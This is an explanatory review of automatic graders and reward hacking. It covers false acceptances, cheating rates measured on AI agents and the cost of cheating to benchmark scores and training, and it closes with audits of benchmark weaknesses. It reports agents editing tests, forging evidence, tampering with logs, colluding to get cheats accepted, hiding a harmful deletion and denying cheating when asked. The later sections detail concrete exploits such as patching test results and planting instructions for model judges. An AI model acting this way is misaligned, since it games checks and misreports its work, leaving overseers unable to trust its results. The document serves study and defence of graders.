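# Testing whether automatic graders reject forged and near-miss answers

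## Automatic graders and the answers that fool them

An automatic grader is a program or a model that decides whether an answer earns credit. Universities use graders to mark programming homework, contests use them to rank entries, and AI developers use them to score and train language models. The idea is nearly as old as programming courses. In 1960, Jack Hollingsworth of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described a grader for an IBM 650 that read punched cards. According to *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021), a blog post about his paper, the grader loaded a student's program, set up input data, ran the program, compared the output with an expected value and punched an error card if the two differed. Code graders still follow much the same steps.

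### One task and its grader

The task is what the instructions ask for, and the solver is the model, agent or person whose answer the grader judges. Many tasks come with a reference solution, an answer that the task's author considers correct.

*Smart Like a Fox* (Kratzke, 2019) studies how first-semester students tricked the grader in two Java courses. It uses a task in which the student must write a function that counts how often a character occurs in a text, ignoring capitalization. The task comes with four examples: "a" occurs once in "Abc", "A" once in "abc", "x" not at all in "ABC", and "!" three times in "!!!". The reference solution converts both the character and the text to lowercase, then goes through the text and adds one for every match.

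Suppose the grader runs the student's function on only those four inputs and accepts it if all four results are right. Each input with its expected result is a unit test. The grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong function, and a false refusal when it fails a correct one, for instance because the function is slow and the time limit is short. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, formally defines false acceptance, the dangerous case. Let A(c) be 1 if the grader accepts an answer c, and T(c) be 1 if c is correct. A false acceptance is any answer with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0.

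*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, defines the false-acceptance rate as the probability that a wrong answer passes and the false-refusal rate as the probability that a correct one fails. The share of passing answers that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with these rates, also depends on how often the solver is wrong. If a solver gives 90 wrong answers and 10 right ones, and the grader passes a tenth of the wrong ones and all of the right ones, then 9 of the 19 passing answers are wrong.

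T(c) also depends on what the designer chooses to require. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct final number reached through invalid reasoning is a false acceptance only if the designer wanted sound reasoning, not just the number.

### Near-misses and forgeries

A near-miss answer looks like an honest attempt but contains a small error that makes it wrong. Near-misses test whether the grader measures the right thing finely enough. For example, a student's function might handle capitals only for the 26 letters of the English alphabet. It passes all four tests, yet it finds one "ä" in "Ää" where there are two. The grader does catch the coarser mistake of forgetting capitals altogether, because that function fails the first test.

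A forged answer is meant to pass without doing the task, by faking the evidence, copying the expected output or interfering with the grading. It tests whether someone can fake the evidence the grader relies on. Kratzke found students doing this in two ways. The grader in those courses computed the expected results by running the reference solution alongside the student's function, and a compiler error message could reveal the reference solution's name. Some students then wrote a function that passed its inputs to the reference solution, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself. Much more rarely, students submitted a program that printed the line the grading system reads as the mark and then exited.

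A function between the two looks up the expected results for the tested inputs in a list instead of counting, and returns an arbitrary number (42 in Kratzke's example) for every other input.

| Submission | "a" in "Abc" | "A" in "abc" | "x" in "ABC" | "!" in "!!!" | "ä" in "Ää" (no test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Near-miss: English capitals only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
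| Forgery: calls the reference solution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Borderline: lists the tested results | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 42 |

One more test would expose the near-miss, but adding tests would never expose the function that calls the reference solution, because it returns the right answer on every input as long as it runs inside the grader. Preventing this requires running the student's code where it cannot reach the grading code.

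The borderline program is a forgery by purpose, since it copies the expected output, but its evidence is genuine. The function ran and returned those four results, and nobody tampered with the grader. A solver could even write such a program without meaning to deceive anyone, by patching one failing test after another. Inputs that the solver has not seen work against it, as they do against near-misses. Kratzke recommends giving a substantial fraction of the points to randomly generated tests. A programming assessment at Coventry University put more weight on its two hidden tests than on its three visible ones, and a function that hard-coded the visible answers could collect only 30% of the marks, according to *Computing with CodeRunner at Coventry University* (2019).

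Ray shows that the two weaknesses need separate fixes. A deliberately weak code grader accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Some of these only printed the expected text, and requiring the function to return its result reduced the number accepted to 26. The grader rejected those 26 only after Ray added hidden tests. The final count of zero applies only to the generated programs Ray tested.

On some tasks, a wrong program can pass many of the tests however well they are chosen. In *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, Forišek (2006) examined recent tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, and found easy but wrong algorithms that earned between 45 and more than 90 of the 100 points on four of them. Carelessly chosen test inputs explained only some of these scores. For example, a task might ask for the fewest colours needed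 to colour a flat, map-like network so that no neighbours match. The answer is never more than four, and the cases that need one or two colours are easy to recognise. A program that handles those cases and otherwise guesses three or four with equal probability will get at least half of the tests right on average, whichever tests the task's author picks.

### What different graders examine

The simplest graders extract the final answer from a response, normalise its format and check whether it agrees with the reference solution, using string rules, a numeric tolerance or algebra. Their usual fault is rejecting correct answers. For example, a plain string match treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. They can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found one such grader accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

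Some graders, like the one for counting characters, run the answer against a set of tests. They tend to err by accepting wrong answers, since an answer can pass a finite set of tests without being correct. But this depends heavily on who writes the tests. In one study that the survey covers, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

An agent that operates a computer may leave no answer to read, so its grader inspects the final state of the environment: files, database contents, server logs. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two flawed checks of this kind in their own benchmark, which measures how well AI agents can attack web applications. In some tasks the agent had to make an application send a request to a forbidden server, and the grader checked only whether a request had arrived. An agent built on GPT-4o,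 which is not a strong reasoner, kept succeeding at a rather complex version of this task because it contacted the server directly, which forged the evidence whether or not it intended to cheat. The other check looked for a delay command in the database's log as proof of a break-in, and agents could satisfy it with a command that the database never executed. Success rates on the affected tasks dropped by up to 10% after Zhu and colleagues restricted who could reach the server, and by up to 32.5% after they required actual data from the database.

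When answers are free text, the grader is often another language model, either prompted or specially trained to judge them. Model judges tend to err towards acceptance. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based answer checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some judges have accepted a response that was just a single colon. But Gupta and Joshi mention a trained judge that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that whether a grader errs towards accepting or rejecting answers depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type.

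Proof checkers such as Lean check each step of a formal mathematical proof mechanically. This is about as strong as grading gets, but Lean's core checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. If someone formalises a theorem with assumptions that can never all hold, a trivial proof passes. Audits have found such vacuous statements in published benchmarks.

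### Early attempts to fool graders

Teachers worried early on that students would fool automatic graders. Forsythe and Wirth (1965), in *Automatic Grading Programs*, describe a Stanford grader that generated different data for every student and every run, so that nobody could collect correct answers on one run and submit them on the next, though they doubted the value of such precautions. Another of their graders checked that a student's routine had not changed its limits and error tolerance, which could also happen by accident. The first systematic attack in this line of work was on an essay grader. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to trick e-rater, a program that scores essays for the Graduate Record Examinations, and told them how it worked, down to particular cue words. According to a summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE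 revised General Test*, edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), 27 people wrote 63 essays. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 got higher scores from e-rater than from human readers. Pushing scores too low worked in only 10 of 24 cases. The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs many times, and later versions of e-rater send such essays to human raters. Programming students have found tricks on their own. About 15% did so in the courses that Kratzke examined, though Kratzke was searching for patterns and cautions against treating the counts as frequencies. AI researchers use the term reward hacking when a solver gains score or reward without doing what the task intends. Amodei and colleagues named it in 2016 as one of the concrete problems of AI safety, and Ray treats faults in graders as an especially tangible version of it.

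### Scoring, training and selection

A benchmark uses a grader to measure how well a solver does on a fixed set of tasks. The score is the share of answers the grader accepts, so a false acceptance makes the solver look better than it is. Benchmarking already involves some selection, because developers keep the prompts, tools and model versions that score well, including any that happen to exploit the grader.

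In training the grader's verdict changes the solver. The common recipe, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has a model produce several answers to a task, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0 according to the grader, and makes the rewarded answers more likely in future. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, computes for each answer an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

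Answers with a positive advantage become more probable. If seven honest attempts in a group of eight fail and one forgery passes, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the forgery gets an advantage of roughly +2.6 and each honest attempt gets roughly −0.4. A genuine solution would have received the same +2.6. If four of the eight answers had passed, each would have received only +1. Training therefore reinforces a forgery most strongly on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely succeed.

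This kind of training does not rule out reward hacking, though some researchers expected it to. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal which holds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That may well be true, but the function with four listed results compiles, and the weak point is the choice of tests.

The solver also doesn't need to see the grader's code, since repeated verdicts are enough. Ray ran a simple search over answer templates, keeping and varying whichever scored best. Against a faulty arithmetic grader, the search reached an average reward of 0.97, but a stricter grader would have accepted only 15% of the answers. When the search ran against the stricter grader, reward and correctness were both 0.76. In separate trials, two queries were enough to find a false acceptance 94 times out of 100. Ray planted the faults and fixed the pool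 of templates in advance, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common such faults are in working graders.

Selection does not expose every fault, either. A solver can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces by chance and that is reliably rewarded. In arithmetic experiments reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues made a grader wrongly reward answers containing the keyword "python", and training cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a false acceptance occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Random errors mostly just slow learning, because they have no pattern for the solver to repeat.

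## How often solvers game graders, and what it costs

Researchers have found that language models cheat on graded tasks, without being asked to, at rates from under 1% to over 90%. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt contained no rule against it and the violation may have been unintentional. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR had seen models edit tests and scoring code, and the data company Scale AI had found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

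### Cheating that nobody asked for

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles. The solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string called the flag. An agent that copies the flag from a published solution ends up with the same string as one that broke in, so the flag is easy evidence to forge. The agents could run code and search the web. A model judge and a pattern-matching program audited every transcript, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Looking up a general technique did not count as cheating.

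When the prompt had no rule about cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, and only one model never cheated. Models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Kouremetis then tried two instructions. One asked for a legitimate solution and ruled out searching for the flag, and the harsher one listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The share of attempts with any cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the harsher instruction, eight models passed tasks by cheating, and the cheating shifted from web search towards probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more when given an instruction against it.

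The agents had a search tool and no rule against using it, so part of the 37.1% comes from models doing something they had no clear reason to avoid. This matters for judging how honest the models are, but not for judging whether the benchmark score can be trusted. The 26.1% is a lower bound on ability, since a model that looked up a solution might have succeeded without it.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result the same month. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

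Some of the newest models cheat much less on more ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario only five times, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably comes from very few runs. Gray Swan also counts more than fooling a grader as cheating. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

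The same model can cheat rarely in one setting and often in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a single sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When that sentence was added to the instructions for lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team agents did.

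Seeing a cheat succeed had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

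The evidence is mixed on how long the effect lasts. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat still cheated more often (70%) than those that had started with an empty record (32%). But in networks of 256 agents, where a planted cheat had spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the study does not show how often such chains start in ordinary use.

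At least one case of grader gaming started outside an experiment. METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for a set of graded tasks called ExploitGym within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

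### Why the rates differ so much

| Measurement | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's review of Cybench logs, as Kouremetis reports it | logs | 0.3% |
| Kouremetis, no rule against cheating | attempts | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis, no rule against cheating | passes | 37.1% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra | runs | 0.8% |
| Faisal on Gray Swan, Gemini 3.8 Flash | runs | 62.8% |
| Vaid, working alone | agents | 7% |
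| Vaid, after seeing an accepted cheat | agents | 94% |

Reported cheating rates differ partly because researchers divide by different totals. In the same Dreadnode runs, cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes and 33.0% of attempts. If only successful cheating counts, the figure is 15.4% of attempts, which is the difference between the two pass rates.

This does not explain why earlier audits of Cybench found so little. Besides NIST's 0.3%, an audit called Meerkat found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis objects that Meerkat ignored failed attempts to cheat, but that cannot explain the tenfold gap, because the 37.1% is also a share of successful runs. The most likely causes are which models were tested, how closely the auditors looked, and how easily the agents could reach published solutions.

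Solvers also cheat more when honest work cannot succeed. In Vaid's problems, correct code always failed a test. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated on them in a majority of cases. NIST notes that more capable models generally cheated more. Models also cheat more on tasks that are possible but hard. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Gupta and Joshi give the cheating rates as 0% to 22.3%. Models with rates close to zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. A low rate on tasks a model finds easy is therefore weak evidence about the tasks it struggles with, which are usually the ones developers care about in training.

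Models differ, but their ranking is not stable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. Yet Vaid cites experiments by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The trend over time is also unclear. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests, but one of the newest models has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

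People and model judges can both be unreliable at noticing cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable hacks in a benchmark of terminal and coding tasks, which lets a program recognise when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable, but it covers only the planted hacks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users about misbehaving agents, of which a model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. These figures do not give a rate, because the reports are unverified and the number of uneventful sessions is unknown.

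### The cost to scores

False acceptances distort a weak solver's score more than a strong solver's. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. A solver that is right 20% of the time gives 200 correct answers in 1,000 attempts. The grader accepts all of these, plus 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are correct. A solver that is right 1% of the time gives only 10 correct answers, and the grader also accepts about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are correct.

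In general, if the solver is right with probability p, and the grader has a false-acceptance rate α and a false-refusal rate β, then

share of accepted answers that are correct = p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

In the example, the stronger solver scores 24% instead of 20%, which is tolerable, but the weaker one scores about 6% instead of 1%. The stronger solver is really 20 times better but looks only four times better. So the same grader can be good enough for an easy benchmark and close to useless for a very hard one.

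In the Dreadnode results, models failed to solve 73.9% of the tasks honestly but passed some of those by cheating, for a false-acceptance rate of roughly 20%. Cheating raised some models' scores up to fivefold and others' by less, so it distorts the ranking as well as the average.

Developers often let a solver retry until the grader accepts an answer. Stroebl and colleagues (2024), cited in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), showed that false acceptances limit this method's accuracy, however much computing is used. Suppose a solver gets a task right 1% of the time. With a perfect grader, it would succeed in about 40% of cases within 50 attempts and 95% within 300. With a grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers, it would get some answer accepted within 50 attempts 95% of the time, but that answer would be correct only 17% of the time, even if the limit were raised to 300 or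 3,000 attempts. As the limit rises, the extra accepted answers come increasingly from tasks that are hard for the solver, where most acceptances are false.

Estimates of how many passing answers on real coding benchmarks are wrong vary almost as much as the cheating rates. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model review passing answers from public leaderboards. It judged 12 of 1,344 wrong on DeepSWE and 4 of 142 wrong on Terminal-Bench 2. TestJack, another audit, generated new tests for each passing answer, kept those that the reference solution passed, and refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing answers on five benchmarks. Both counts include honest mistakes as well as forgeries.

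Weak tests may also favour solvers on particular tasks. Rajan examined the results of 134 public submissions on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. The pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks whose tests were known to accept a wrong fix than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap comes from how Rajan found the weak tests. A model searched for wrong fixes that pass, which works only on tasks that the model can pass at all, and other solvers find those tasks easier too. After Rajan allowed for this and pooled three searches, a modest difference remained (p = 0.014).

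### The cost to training

In training, what matters most is whether the solver can cause the grader's errors. If it cannot, and the errors are random, a single number describes how much they weaken the learning signal:

J = 1 − α − β

To see why, compare the average rewards. A correct answer earns 1 − β on average and a wrong one earns α, so being correct is worth J more. The mean reward over all answers is p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α, which simplifies to α + Jp. Training algorithms of the kind described earlier subtract the mean reward of the group from each answer's reward. On average this leaves

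correct answer: (1 − β) − (α + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong answer: α − (α + Jp) = −Jp

With a perfect grader the values would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors multiply both by J and change nothing else. The false-acceptance rate, which inflates every score, disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. (Group Relative Policy Optimization also divides by the standard deviation, which adds a further factor, so the scaling is exact only without that step.)

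The grader with 5% false acceptances has J = 0.95. It makes a weak solver's score meaningless, but on average it keeps 95% of the learning signal. The model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones has J = 0.50, so on average it keeps about half the signal. The random noise does not shrink along with the signal, so training needs more attempts to average it out.

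Experiments reviewed by Gupta and Joshi mostly fit this picture. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives J = 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With half the questions flipped, J is zero and the model learned nothing. When J is below zero, training pushes the solver towards wrong answers. But J alone doesn't predict the outcome, even when errors are random. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where J is still 0.4. At the same J, false acceptances also do more damage than false refusals. In code experiments by Rad and colleagues with J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false refusals and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a clean grader.

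The derivation no longer holds if some wrong answers are more likely to pass than others and the solver can learn to produce them. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and one answer in 100 contains a keyword that the grader always rewards. Before training, the false-acceptance rate is about 1% and J is about 0.99, so the grader looks excellent. The mean reward is about 0.21. An answer with the keyword earns 1, which is 0.79 above the mean, while an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, slightly below it. Training therefore makes the keyword more common, and the false-acceptance rate rises. Once every answer in a group contains the keyword, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so nothing moves the solver back towards honest attempts.

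This mechanism caused the collapse that Egashira and colleagues produced with the keyword "python". It also suggests why a keyword that worked only half the time did not cause a collapse, because a trick spreads only if it earns more reward than honest work. A third keyword, "Certainly", stopped progress at 64.3% correct answers without destroying what the model had learned. In these experiments, the damage depended on how much reward the trick earned and how often the untrained model already produced it.

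Those keywords were planted, but solvers have found similar faults in real graders. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to accept answers with a reasoning-like opening, and 94.26% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. When Wu and Tang let a small model overwrite its own grader, the model ended up hacking in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Helff and colleagues found a slower failure using logic puzzles that ask for a general rule, with a grader that checked only the labels the rule should predict. Models learned to list the labels, and the training reward and true performance diverged from about step 250.

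The best evidence that false acceptances can be harmless comes from Zhang, who studied naturally occurring faults rather than planted ones. Zhang trained a small model on 250 short Python tasks from the public MBPP set. Half the runs took their rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and half from automatically generated tests, about a hundred per task. The runs were otherwise identical, and Zhang fixed the main analysis before seeing the data. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out tasks, where the larger test set scored both groups, the runs trained with the larger set finished only 0.20 points ahead. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

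Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that the weak tests falsely rewarded and could confirm real bugs in about half (47.57%). But their share stayed level from the first training steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. The largest category contained 55 wrong programs, all different, with no sign of a common trick. The results probably differ from those of the keyword experiments mainly because a keyword earns a reward on every task, whereas a bug that gets past one task's three tests earns a reward only on that task. Two other small models gave similar results, but all three had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so larger solvers on longer tasks could still find a trick worth repeating.

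### Wrong answers in training data

False acceptances also get into training data, because developers often train a coding model to imitate another model's attempts that passed the tests. Rajan checked SWE-smith, a public collection of such attempts that its makers had used to train a coding agent. Rajan ran 873 of the accepted fixes, all different from the reference solution, alongside that solution. In 169 cases (19.4%) the two behaved differently on an input that the task description mentions. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different ordering. No person labelled the fixes, but a model reviewer judged 60 of them wrong (6.9%). A second model, which did not see the first review, agreed on 56 of these and added 32 more. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must judge a fix wrong, and 10.5% if one is enough.

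The wrong fixes include near-misses and forgeries. One loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Another detected the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. A third removed security checks from a login service. The same procedure gave 5.4% in a second collection, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

Rajan does not claim that these examples harm the models trained on them, and Zhang's result is a reason not to assume they do. But even a small share of examples can matter if they teach a model to game the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first imitated recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four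 hacked little or not at all. Two of the eight models that skipped the imitation stage also learned to hack, but their true performance only levelled off.

There is also evidence that the damage can spread beyond the graded tasks. Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack and trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, thezvi reports that learning to hack also made the model misaligned in other ways. Safety training with chat-style prompts then produced good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent. Preventing the hacking avoided the problem, and so did presenting the hacks as acceptable during training, even though the model still learned them. This suggests that the harm comes from the model learning that it is cheating. Zhang points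 out that honest-looking wrong programs lack this element of cheating, but did not test whether rewarding them also causes wider misalignment.

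## Inspecting a grader for weaknesses

The easiest way to find a grader's weaknesses is to read it before anyone attacks it. The inspector lists every input that the solver can influence, marks where the solver's work meets code or data that the grader trusts, and identifies the evidence each check relies on. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest asking of each input, "what if the agent controlled this?"

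Their main example is SWE-bench, whose Verified version is the benchmark of bug fixes mentioned earlier. The solver submits a patch, a set of changes to a program's files. The grader then goes through five steps.

| Step | Can the solver influence it? | What the grader relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the patch | Yes, and the patch can add new files | The changed program |
| Restore the original test files | No, but files that the patch added stay in place | No other file affecting the tests |
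| Run the tests | Yes, because the test program also loads settings from the patched files | Each test reporting its true result |
| Read the log | Yes, through whatever the test run prints | Lines listing the tests that passed |
| Compute the score | Only through the log | The log |

The weak point is the added files. One kind of settings file loads automatically when the tests start and can change the result each test reports. Wang and colleagues passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a nine-line settings file. Someone who read only the tests would have missed the problem, because it wasn't in them.

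Some inputs to a grader are easy to overlook. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) describe a task that asks for a program with a Python side and a C side. The tests run the Python side first and then the compiled C side in the same environment, so the Python side can replace the C program with one that prints the expected answer. They found another overlooked input in a grader of their own, which used a number from the submission to decide how much memory to reserve. A submission that reported a huge number could have used up all the memory on the grading machine.

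### Eight kinds of weakness

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking in benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes. They also wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The last column gives one of the checklist's recommendations for each class.

| Weakness | Example | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The tests run where the agent worked, so the agent can replace the program that runs them. | Run the grading code outside the agent's environment. |
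| Reachable answers | A file on the agent's computer or a public website contains the correct answers. | Keep answers and scoring criteria off the agent's file system. |
| Execution of submitted code | The grader treats a text answer as program code and runs it with the grader's own permissions. | Read answers as data, and check their format first. |
| Instructions planted for a model judge | The answer includes a sentence telling the judge to mark it correct. | Mark clearly where the agent's text begins and ends. |
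| Weak string matching | The grader looks for the right number anywhere in the answer, so a list of all numbers up to 999 passes. | Try answers that should not match. |
| Gaps in the logic | The scoring program crashes, and the grader doesn't count the attempt as a failure. | Submit empty answers to every task and look for any score above zero. |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader reads the score from a file that the agent could have written. | Copy the agent's files out before inspecting them, and check that the scoring scripts are unchanged. |
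| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or internet access that the task does not require. | Grant only what each task needs. |

Shared environments and execution of submitted code are separate weaknesses that are easy to confuse. In a shared environment, the solver changes files or programs that the grader uses later. A grader that executes submitted code can be vulnerable even on a separate machine, because the submission contains the attack. One check in OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop tasks, had the second weakness. The grader read a list of favourite applications from the agent's virtual machine and ran the text as code on its own computer.

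Logic gaps can be much simpler. Wang and colleagues mention that one check in the FieldWorkArena benchmark confirms only that the last message came from the assistant, so any reply passes.

The classes overlap, so counts by class depend on judgement. Wang and colleagues use the settings-file trick to illustrate a shared environment, but their results list it under trust in untrusted output. Houlamy and colleagues sort attacks into six classes and note that one attack can belong to several. Two of their classes have no separate entry in the list of eight: interference between one test and the next, as in the Python and C task, and output designed to overload or confuse the program that reads it. They also compared seven existing frameworks for running and grading agents and found that none prevents forged test reports by design, so a benchmark can inherit this weakness from the framework it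 uses.

### How small weaknesses combine

A weakness that looks harmless on its own can enable an attack when combined with others. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. The agent has to predict labels for a test set, and file permissions prevent it from reading the true labels. But the agent also has internet access, which some agents need to contact a language model. Its environment contains the script that split the original data into training and test sets, which uses a fixed random seed and so produces the same split every time. An agent can download the original data, rerun the script and recover the hidden labels. Wang and colleagues got perfect scores in 74 of the 75 competitions this way, without bypassing the file permissions.

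Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal tasks, had a similar weakness. Its grader ran the tests in the environment where the agent had worked, and the test script began by downloading an installer for the testing software. An agent could replace the download tool with one that delivered a fake installer, which then installed a test program that always reported success. An inspector who looked only at the tests and the scoring code would not have examined the download tool.

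Rating each weakness separately therefore underestimates the danger. Wang and colleagues rate excessive permissions by what they make possible when combined with other faults. In one group of tasks in AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, the grader ran submitted answers as code, which was enough to let a solver fake scores. The container it ran in also had administrator rights and access to the controls of the host machine's container software. The tasks needed neither, and with them the same flaw could have given a solver control of the whole machine.

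### BenchJack's automated audit

Reading every benchmark by hand takes a long time, and each new version needs another reading. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to automate the work with a coding agent, for which they used Claude Code. (They also used it to patch benchmarks over several rounds.)

The audit has three stages. In the first, reconnaissance, the agent finds the scoring code and task definitions and maps where the solver's output reaches the grader. In the second, it scans for each of the eight weaknesses, using programs that search for known patterns such as commands that run text as code, and records where each weakness is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. In the third, it writes an attack, runs it through the benchmark and revises the attack to pass as many tasks as possible. This tests the earlier findings, because checking a score is easier than judging from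 the code whether a weakness matters.

The rules for a fair attack are meant to match the conditions of a normal evaluation. The attack must start the benchmark through its official entry point, using the standard agent program or a minimal one. It may not alter the benchmark beforehand or rely on operator error. It may use only information a model could see and actions a model could take during the run. If the benchmark supplies a working agent program, a script replaces the language model and sends that program prepared responses.

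BenchJack built a working attack on all ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed without solving them | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Changing the results that tests report |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | Replacing the program that reads the test output |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | Writing the score file in advance |
| Terminal-Bench | all | Replacing a tool that the test script uses |
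| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | Writing the score file and replacing the test program |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | Getting the grader to run text as code, and faking the files it checks |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | Opening the file of reference answers in the agent's browser |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Recovering hidden labels from public data |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | Submitting code that alters the grader |
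| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | Submitting an answer that the grader runs as code |

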